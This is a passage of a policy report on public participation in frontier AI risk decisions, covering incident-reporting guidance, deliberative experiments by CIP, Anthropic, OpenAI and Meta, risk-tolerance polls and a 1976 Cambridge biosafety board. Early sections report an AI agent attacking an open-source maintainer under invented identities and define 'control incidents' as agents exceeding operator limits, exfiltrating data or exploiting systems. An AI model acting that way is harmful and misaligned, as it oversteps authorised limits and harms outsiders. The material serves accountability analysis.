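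The open-source maintainer discovered the attack after noticing a problem while reviewing the code. The maintainer could see only a contribution and some insistent strangers. The invented identities did not name an AI company, so even a good complaints page on Anthropic's website would have been little use at that point. The AI Security Institute published its own investigation in October and said that no harm had resulted.

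The maintainer needed someone to get in touch and explain what had happened, whereas the nurse in the hospital example knew which product had given her the wrong answer and needed somewhere to report it. A channel for incoming reports, like the one in Measure 3.3, helps people who know what affected them. Everyone else depends on the organisation that ran the test to find out whom it affected and tell them, which Manage 4.3 covers.

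Nobody had asked either victim beforehand. The institute ran its test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. There were good reasons to study the model in that state, but the choice exposed outsiders to some risk, and they had no say in it. Software maintainers had an obvious interest in how the test was run. The institute could not have asked all of them for consent, but it could have asked a few what precautions they would expect before anyone ran such a test on a live network.

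The strongest form of accountability so far has been a government lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit, unlike a feedback form, can compel a company to answer, but it comes after the event, and the attorney general decides whether to bring it.

### What the October practices would change

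NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance in mid-October in response to incidents of this kind. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and it is more specific about outsiders than the AI RMF. The guidance recommends that developers set up channels to receive incident reports and for information from affected third parties. After an incident, developers should coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly.

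The agencies also define a "control incident" broadly, as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break through the limits their operator has set. NSA (2026) gives examples such as moving sensitive data without permission and exploiting weaknesses to get into a system. The event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside. Near-misses are a separate category, and a developer can learn from them that its controls have gaps. The attempt on the open-source project would almost certainly qualify as an incident under this definition, even though the maintainer stopped it, but California's reporting channel might not cover it.

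A developer that followed the practices would give victims outside the company an address to write to, and would contact victims who had not written. The three companies' frontier frameworks promise neither. The guidance covers evaluators as well as developers, so an organisation that only tests another company's model would take on the same tasks if it followed the guidance, which would help in a case like the maintainer's. The guidance is voluntary in the United States and has no force over a British institute.

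NIST, NSA and CISA say that some of the practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity, and they let each organisation set its own criteria for scoring severity. A company could therefore rate an attack on a small volunteer project as minor and conclude that it need do little in response. The AI RMF has the same weakness where it ties consultation to an organisation's own risk tolerance.

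Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. This is harsh, since the guidance includes both a reporting channel and coordination with affected parties, but it is fair about the emphasis. Most of the ten practices cover how a developer controls and monitors its own systems, collects evidence and shuts agents down. Reporting is the last of the five stages. Under the guidance, a company's senior executives should hear about the risks before they decide whether to restart a halted project. An organisation that the project had attacked would have a strong interest in that decision, and it might know better than the executives how well the company had cleaned up.

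NIST has at least consulted more widely in its work on incidents. In May 2026 it held a workshop on the subject with more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and other communities, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). One task NIST took from the workshop was to clarify the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. The open-source maintainer was none of these, so NIST would also need to clarify which of the three should warn outsiders like the maintainer.

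## Experiments in public input to AI models

AI companies have run experiments that let ordinary people influence a model, but few of these experiments dealt with severe risks. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked around a thousand people or more how chatbots or AI agents should behave. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the answers, and OpenAI changed some of its written rules. In the published accounts, no company asked participants how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards, how good those safeguards must be, or whether to release a particular model.

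### Ranking the risks of AI

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that develops ways for the public to shape technology, ran the company-backed exercise that came closest to addressing severe risks. It surveyed 1,000 Americans whose age, gender, income and region matched national statistics. CIP's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes OpenAI as a "committed audience", which meant that OpenAI would meet some of the participants and respond to the results, but did not promise to act on them.

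Participants completed a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public". The format was a wiki survey, in which people vote on one another's answers as well as the organisers'. The website showed participants two statements at a time, they picked one, and each statement was scored on its wins and losses. The final pool held 136 statements, 92 from CIP and 44 from participants. The five highest-scoring statements all came from participants.

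| Statement, in shortened form | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, and don't rely too much on something they don't understand | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| AI has controls for checking facts and detecting planned violence, and doesn't answer harmful questions | 64 |
| AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons | 35 |
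| AI should be free to speak as it wishes, as people are | 33 |
| Get rid of regulations and let AI run wild | 20 |

CIP also sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, understanding and governance had the highest average scores, ahead of every specific type of risk. Misuse ranked first among the risks, but the category combined biological weapons with scams, surveillance and disinformation, so its rank is weak evidence of how participants viewed biological weapons. "Advanced AI", which covered systems that take over or develop survival instincts, ranked sixth overall and third among the risks, behind misuse and poor or untruthful performance.

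Participants had to choose between two statements even if they agreed with both, so a low score means only that they usually chose the other statement. The low score for regulating AI like nuclear weapons therefore does not show that people thought the comparison was overblown. That statement also fitted the question badly, since choosing it meant saying that they "want to make sure" that AI models are dangerous.

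CIP's moderators removed statements that nobody could act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". This made sense for a project meant to find risks that researchers could build tests for. But one possible answer to catastrophic risk is not to build a system, and the exercise could not record that answer.

Six participants then met with OpenAI and talked mainly about people depending too heavily on AI. One compared it to satellite navigation, which has left many people unable to find their way with a map. Another, who had no technical training, feared that governments and other people would rely on AI for so many decisions that people would lose control over their lives. This loss of control would happen more slowly than the kinds described in most frontier frameworks.

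OpenAI replied that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to work it was already doing. It expressed general support for the recommendations but did not commit to a specific change. This was consulting on the four-level scale of influence. CIP did not survey participants' opinions before and after the discussion, so it is unknown whether the discussion changed them.

### Turning votes into training principles

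Later in 2023, Anthropic and CIP used the public's answers to train a model. They used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles, called a constitution. An AI system compares possible responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the model learns from those choices. Anthropic had chosen the principles for its Claude models itself. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes this experiment, which used principles from the public instead.

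"Collective Constitutional AI" recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. An earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. The filter is reasonable for a question about chatbots but would be hard to justify for one about pandemics, which could also kill people unfamiliar with generative AI.

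Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Before adding a statement, they had to vote on at least 30 others, or on all of them if there were fewer, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 statements remained after moderation.

The researchers next had to decide which statements had enough support. The software found two groups of participants who tended to vote alike. The researchers then gave each statement a group-aware consensus score by estimating the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplying those shares together.

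Suppose a group of 700 people and a group of 300 vote on two statements. The first is that an AI model should refuse every question about dangerous viruses. The second is that it should tell users when it has left something out of an answer.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 700 | Agree in the group of 300 | Agree overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every question about dangerous viruses | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 |
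| Tell users when an answer leaves something out | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 |

The rule on viruses wins an ordinary vote, with 690 supporters against 650. The other rule wins easily under group-aware consensus, because multiplying each group's share of supporters sharply lowers the score of a statement that one group dislikes.

Neither statement would have made it into the public constitution. Huang and colleagues took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, and the lowest score they accepted was 0.723. With two equally supportive groups, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each to reach that score. With three, it needs about 90%, so the same cut-off is stricter if the software finds more groups.

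*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the experiment as more democratic but describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". That description is only partly fair, because the formula is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a smaller one. But it protects only the groups that the software detects. In a sample of about a thousand people divided into two groups, a handful of infection-control nurses would be counted with the larger group whose votes were most like theirs.

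The formula also has a drawback for decisions about catastrophic risk, because it selects rules that nearly everybody supports and drops the contested ones. A company can leave a contested rule out of a chatbot's constitution, but it can't avoid choosing a risk tolerance, because releasing a model means accepting some level of risk whether or not people agree on it.

After choosing the statements, the researchers merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

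The two models scored almost the same on tests of language understanding (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard model) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in a test of stereotypes. People who compared the two found them about equally helpful but rated the standard model slightly better on harmlessness, a difference that was barely statistically significant. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

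So public input did not noticeably damage the model, which answers one practical objection to collecting it. It is less clear how closely the model followed the public's principles. Huang and colleagues could not measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such models follow a specific principle. Participants also had no say in how to resolve conflicts between principles, because the researchers left those trade-offs to the model. Decisions about catastrophic risk largely involve such trade-offs. For example, the hospital described earlier wanted both accurate advice about pathogens and protection against people who would misuse it.

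The public's votes largely determined the content of the experimental model's constitution, within limits that the researchers set, but had much less effect on Anthropic's products. The constitution for the Claude 3 models, released in March 2024, included one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic has since worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) on testing how well AI models answer legal and farming questions in India, according to CIP's *Democracy and AI*, a review of 2025. Those tests draw on local people's experience, but they measure a model's performance rather than letting people set its rules.

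### OpenAI's rules for model behaviour

OpenAI launched its own programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, in May 2023. It gave grants to ten teams to work on methods of consulting the public about how AI should behave. OpenAI's list of teams includes Ubuntu-AI, which worked on including African creative work, and a joint project of vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation group, and Chatham House, a British think tank. The teams' findings did not bind OpenAI. In January 2024, OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to continue the work, according to CryptoRank's *OpenAI Establishes Collective Alignment Team to Harness Public Insights for AI Development*.

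The team's main published result concerns the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained the ranking.

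OpenAI then had one of its reasoning models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches the participants' views, because OpenAI had already trained the reasoning model on data about human preferences, which could explain some of the agreement.

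A researcher and an automated system separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It published proposals it adopted as well as proposals it did not. Its *Preparedness Framework* does not assure outside experts that OpenAI will similarly disclose how it handled their input.

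Participants never saw the final proposals, so they could not say whether OpenAI had understood their views. They judged each answer on its own, while OpenAI's reviewers considered dangers that participants had no reason to think about, such as whether a more permissive rule could allow mass manipulation. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, particularly platform-wide rules that customers can't override.

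This caution is sensible, since someone who ranks a few responses has not considered what a million users might do with a rule. But it also gives the public the least influence over the highest-stakes rules. The consultation covered only the Model Spec, not the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI uses to make release decisions. In a later explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI said it was still investing in methods like collective alignment.

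### Meta's forums with Stanford

Meta's Community Forums use Deliberative Polling, in which a sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. The difference between the two sets of answers shows how much participants' opinions changed.

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab designed the forums with Meta. The lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* covers the first forum on generative AI, and its *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers the second, which had 887 participants according to Meta. Five other companies joined Meta for a third, which the lab describes in *People Shaping AI*. The lab also organised a poll about Colorado's AI law, which it summarises in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

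| Date | Companies | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Meta | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should engage with users |
| October 2024 | Meta | 887 in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa | How AI agents should personalise their help and interact with users |
| October 2025 | None listed | 202 across the United States and 52 in Colorado | A state law on AI systems that make decisions about people, for example in housing and health care |
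| November 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash | 503 in the United States and India | How people should use AI agents, and with what safeguards |

Participants in the November 2025 forum were comfortable with AI agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to those tasks if the agent needed the user's approval before acting. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent, and preferred that it ask about their cultural norms rather than guess.

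The "high-risk" tasks here are ones that could go badly for the person using the agent. User approval works well against an unwanted bank transfer, but it doesn't protect a bystander, such as the maintainer of an open-source project that an agent attacks, or guard against a user who wants to cause harm.

Meta has said more about why it runs the forums than about what it has changed because of them. Broxmeyer (2024) wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta was publishing the 2023 results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists no product, safeguard or release that changed as a result of the latest forum. Cohere's chief AI officer said that participants' views underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities, which suggests that participants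 agreed with the company more than they influenced it.

Stanford expected more companies to join another forum in 2026. Meta, Microsoft and Cohere all have frontier safety frameworks, so they could use the same kind of forum to ask the public about catastrophic risk.

### What happens when people discuss severe risks

A citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland gave ordinary people more freedom to choose the subject. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The organisers invited 7,000 randomly selected residents, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 offered to attend for four days. A weighted draw then selected a group of 40 that roughly matched the region's population.

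The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 81% of survey respondents were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, and 63% about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. Only a few of the assembly's 20 proposals relate to these risks, including a task force against cybercrime and a body to audit ethical compliance. Most of the others concern education, jobs, research funding, copyright and social life. In their opening message, participants called for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions autonomously, but they did not make this a separate proposal.

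Several things may explain why participants who worried about losing control of AI spent the four days on other problems. The introductory talk covered AI's history, how it works and what resources it needs, and a discussion with politicians covered data security and regulation. Participants may also have thought that Switzerland could do little about companies in California. A company that wants people's views on catastrophic risk would have to ask about it directly.

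Self-selected groups can also stray from their topic. A peace campaign's inquiry into AI risk met for five weeks, and the first recommendation in Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) is about data centres' use of water and energy.

At a Harvard University event in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk on why advanced AI threatens human survival, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies faced little outside interference.

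Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their estimate, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The 15 people who knew little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimates and none lowering them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. These figures don't represent the public, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and already gave far higher estimates than AI researchers had in an earlier survey.

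Other discussions, by contrast, made people more positive about AI. NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that at Meta's 2023 forum, the share of 393 American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, a net change of about 18 people. In Switzerland, the 39 assembly members who completed a final questionnaire said that, on average, their view of AI had become more favourable, a shift EPFL calls statistically significant.

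In all three cases, opinion moved in a direction that suited the host or the main speaker. Meta sells AI products, EPFL's AI Center does AI research, and Soares campaigns against building superhuman AI. The Swiss participants named EPFL as a possible recipient of the research funding they proposed, although they gave it high marks for neutrality. Three very different events don't prove that the host determined the result, and participants may simply have learned something. But host influence is a serious enough possibility that a company shouldn't write the briefing for a discussion of its own model. In November 2025, Stanford set a good precedent by having academics and civil-society groups check the briefing material. Stanford also used control groups in some of its polls, including Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024), to separate the effect of discussion from changes that would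 have happened anyway.

### How close these exercises came to a release decision

CIP originally had larger decisions in mind. *Alignment Assemblies*, its description of the programme that included the work with Anthropic and OpenAI, listed "how and when to release models" and "what constitutes appropriate risk" among the choices made by too few people. The exercises with the two companies did not put either choice to the public.

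The strongest claim of influence since then comes from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), in its review of 2025. That year CIP held six international dialogues with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries. It also runs Weval, a platform that turns the priorities of experts and the public into tests for AI models. CIP writes that these tests "influenced model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning", but it doesn't name a company, a model or a decision that changed, so outsiders can't check the claim. The same review describes making public input a routine part of release decisions as a goal for 2027.

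Time only partly explains the companies' reluctance. CIP collected its votes on AI risks in two weeks, although it didn't publish the results until October. A company could run a similar exercise alongside a major revision of its frontier framework.

The choice of method matters more, because none of these exercises was designed to find out how much risk people would accept. A wiki survey ranks concerns but can't show how much of any one risk people would tolerate. Group-aware consensus leaves out whatever people disagree about. Ranking a chatbot's answers shows what people prefer in single conversations, while a decision on releasing a model affects everyone at once and may be irreversible.

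Deliberative Polling is the easiest of these methods to adapt. Suppose a company has a model that could speed up vaccine research but might also help someone make a biological weapon. The company could release the model now with a filter that wrongly blocks some hospitals, give it only to verified laboratories, or wait six months for a better filter. Biologists and security specialists would estimate the benefits and dangers of each option, and an independent organisation would explain those estimates to a random sample of the public. Participants would choose an option before and after discussing all three, and say what probability of disaster would change their minds.

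Such a poll would only be consultation unless the company promised to follow the result. The company would also decide what to ask, which is one reason some people want a body that companies don't control. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), for example, proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments.

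## Surveys of how much AI risk people accept

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want the government to do more to regulate it. Very few surveys have asked people how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept, which is what a company decides when it sets a risk tolerance. The closest one, from Australia, suggests that many people would accept much less risk than experts think AI poses. Nobody can say whether the public would accept less risk than the leading companies do, because those companies have not put a number on the risk they accept.

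### Support for regulation

In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 American adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 65% said too little and 8% too much. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May, 77% of registered voters told Fox News it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September poll by the AP-NORC Center in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly.

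Differences by party are less consistent. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said that the government had done too little. But Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports a small gap in the opposite direction, with 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats in favour of regulating AI. Because the Annenberg question was about the government's record, some Democrats may have been judging President Trump.

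These polls are weak evidence of people's views on catastrophic risk. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he could reasonably say that AI is moving too fast without thinking about pandemics. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the 1,000 registered voters in a July survey worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families.

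### How the alternative changes the answer

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause to put safeguards in place. Austin doesn't describe the sample or give the wording of the questions. Austin describes the pause as covering both AI development and data centre construction, so some of the 63% may object to a data centre near their home but not to AI research.

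Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025. Its question was cleaner because it mentioned only AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, and 67% favoured a temporary pause on developing them until stronger regulations are in place.

Support for a pause also depends on the alternative. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proves them safe. According to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by a wide margin, but only a third as many chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

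| Survey | What people considered | For stopping | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show that they control it | 82% | 8% |
| Verasight | A pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks | 67% | 16% |
| Wall Street Journal, cited by Austin | A pause in AI development and data centre construction | 63% | Not given |
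| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |

The 82% and the 21% come from the same survey, but people only had to agree with a statement in the first case and had to give up something else they might want in the second. The institute also asked about banning local data centres, wording the ban identically each time. Support for the ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres with no AI rules to data centres with guardrails.

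So the Journal's 63% could mostly reflect opposition to having no safeguards. The evidence for a general preference for oversight is much stronger. The institute tested it in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Its respondents came from opt-in online panels, so the exact figures may be off, but other pollsters have also found majorities.

An Australian survey by the Minderoo Foundation (2026), which campaigns for safe AI, shows a similar effect. A balanced approach to regulation was the most popular option, but when the foundation removed it, 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones. Only 9% of respondents had heard of Australia's AI Safety Institute. People who don't know which bodies exist can still have sound views about how much danger is tolerable, but their answers about who should regulate AI are probably less settled.

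### Who should set the limit

American voters mostly want someone other than AI companies to set the rules. The AI Policy Institute found that they preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74% wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026). Voters were more divided over who should regulate AI in a December 2025 Fox News survey, although eight in ten favoured a careful approach, as Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

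The best evidence that people want a say themselves is a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. If the question drew that contrast, it was easy to agree with, since few people would choose the billionaires. The poll was also for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed.

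The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. People can want the public to be in charge without wanting to spend their own time on it. Only about 2.5% of the residents invited to the Swiss citizens' assembly offered to attend. That is enough to fill an assembly, but it means a company can't assume that most people who want stricter rules would help write them.

Experts have given more direct answers about who should decide. In September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The specialists rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

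| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

In today's frontier frameworks, each company sets its own thresholds. This arrangement received the lowest rating of all 98 statements in the survey. Respondents gave one of the highest ratings, 1.54, to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set.

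The specialists rated input from the general public at 0.66, below input from the people most affected by the risks (1.04) and from academic and research institutions (1.43). Some warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. Ranking affected people above the public makes sense for a hiring system but is harder to apply to a pandemic, which could affect anyone.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In one of these measures, a third party such as a regulator sets a limit, and a company that crosses it must halt immediately. The share of experts who thought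 this would work ranged from 51% to 78%, depending on the kind of risk. This result is the source of another figure, that between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the survey asked whether the measure would be effective, not whether third parties should set the thresholds.

Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. The researchers caution that experts who thought a measure would work didn't necessarily support adopting it. The survey didn't include a version in which the company sets its own limit, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit experts attributed to the third party and how much to the compulsory halt. Several experts doubted that companies would stop.

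Only 76 of the 303 experts approached completed the survey. About 40% of respondents worked for non-profits and 8% in industry, so the sample probably leans towards people who worry about AI. The 27 measures did not include public consultation, although some experts suggested civic consultation before a model's release.

### How much risk people would accept

The 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence asked about specific levels of risk. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, describes the answers of 933 Australians in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026). Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years. 94% expected AI to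 be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

These answers don't reflect a single risk tolerance. Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at one in 30 million, so it would take about 300,000 flights to reach a 1% risk of dying. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% of them asked for airline-level safety but did not refuse the 1% gamble. The first question may have made them think of everyday products like chatbots, while the second involved enormous benefits. Support for the delay doesn't mean that people find a 0.5% risk acceptable, since they were only comparing it with 5%. Noetel's article paraphrases the questions, and the exact wording matters a good deal because the answers are so sensitive to framing.

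The 4,000 in the title compares AI with aviation. About 150 people a year die on commercial flights, and 4,000 times that is 600,000. The 600,000 is a yearly average that reflects a small chance of an enormous disaster, based on forecasters' estimates of a 2% to 12% risk of catastrophe by 2100. Far fewer people than that are dying because of AI now.

Whether a given AI risk would be acceptable by the standards of nuclear power depends on how a catastrophe is defined. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year for each plant, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. A 2% risk of an AI catastrophe, spread evenly over 75 years, would be about one in 3,750 a year. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk would be almost three times the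 British limit. If it would kill one person in ten, each person's risk would be about one in 37,500, which is within the limit but far above the broadly acceptable level.

Limits of this kind can also apply to the risk to a single person. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes individual risk, the yearly chance that a particular person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. Somebody might accept a one in 37,500 chance of dying in a car crash but refuse the same chance of dying along with a tenth of humanity, so a survey needs separate questions about the two kinds of risk.

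People also find very small probabilities hard to judge. Hardly anyone has had to choose between a risk of one in 100,000 and one in a million, so respondents may base their answers on the numbers in the survey. Researchers could test this by starting half the sample at 1% and the other half at 0.01%. If the second group settled on much lower limits, the answers would reflect the questionnaire more than any firm opinion.

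Specialists' answers have these problems too. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The mean was 16.2%, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The median at the Harvard event described earlier was between 40% and 60%. Kestin and Soares attribute the difference partly to who was in the room, but also to a change in the wording and to having their audience pick from ranges instead of writing a number. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least concerned.

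All of these are estimates of how large the risk is. Two people who would both accept a 1% risk will still disagree about releasing a model if one thinks the risk is 0.1% and the other thinks it is 10%. No survey appears to have asked AI researchers and the public the same question about how much risk is acceptable, so there is no direct evidence that researchers are more willing to take risks than other people.

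### Whether the companies accept more risk than the public

Noetel writes that AI researchers and company chief executives put the risk of catastrophe at between 2% and 25%. Half of the Australians surveyed would refuse a risk of 1%. The executives' decision to keep building AI doesn't necessarily mean that they accept more risk than the public, because they may believe that competitors would create the same danger anyway or that their own company's work reduces it. A company's risk tolerance concerns the risk that its own models add, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not published a maximum for that.

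Capability thresholds imply a tolerance for risk, as Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. But outsiders can't calculate a probability from a threshold alone. One company's threshold, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, is a model that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Suppose two companies adopt the same threshold, and 1,000 people a year try to misuse each company's model. The first company's safeguards let through one attempt in 100, and the second's let through one in 10,000. If one in 100 of the people who get through carries out an attack, the first company should expect an attack every ten years and the second every thousand years.

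Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has come closer than most to describing a risk tolerance. Austin quotes him as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin replies that the vast majority of people would not make that trade, but the surveys don't establish this. About half of the Australians surveyed refused a 1% risk of catastrophe, which is well short of a vast majority, and Altman may have had much smaller harms in mind. Pollsters could ask the public about his trade only if OpenAI said how bad those things might be and how likely.

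## Case histories from other hazardous technologies and from government consultations

AI companies have not said how large a chance of disaster they would accept. In 1988, Britain's nuclear safety regulator published such figures and invited comments. In 1976, a board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reviewed genetic research that some scientists feared could create new diseases, and the city turned the board's conditions into law.

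Cases like these tend to become famous because they went unusually well or badly, so they show what public participation can do but are poor evidence of its usual effects. Better evidence is scarce. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) write in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* that researchers have rarely evaluated such exercises rigorously, perhaps because it is hard to do.

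### A residents' board in Cambridge

Recombinant DNA research combines genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s, scientists often worked with *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some worried that an altered strain could escape and make people ill. Leading researchers suspended their own experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar, California, the next year to recommend safety guidelines. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes a split among politically active scientists. Radicals wanted the public to help choose which research went ahead, while reformers thought scientists should take the lead because they had the expertise to judge the risks. Frontier AI companies now rely on invited experts for much the same reason.

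The dispute reached Cambridge in 1976, when Harvard University planned a special laboratory for this work. After two packed hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month pause on the more dangerous classes of experiment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also called for a review board. The Harvard Crimson reported that the city manager picked nine people he described as laymen. They included a nun who worked as a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. None had done biology research, according to Cambridge Day. But the board wasn't a cross-section of the city, since a random draw would have been unlikely to include two former city councillors.

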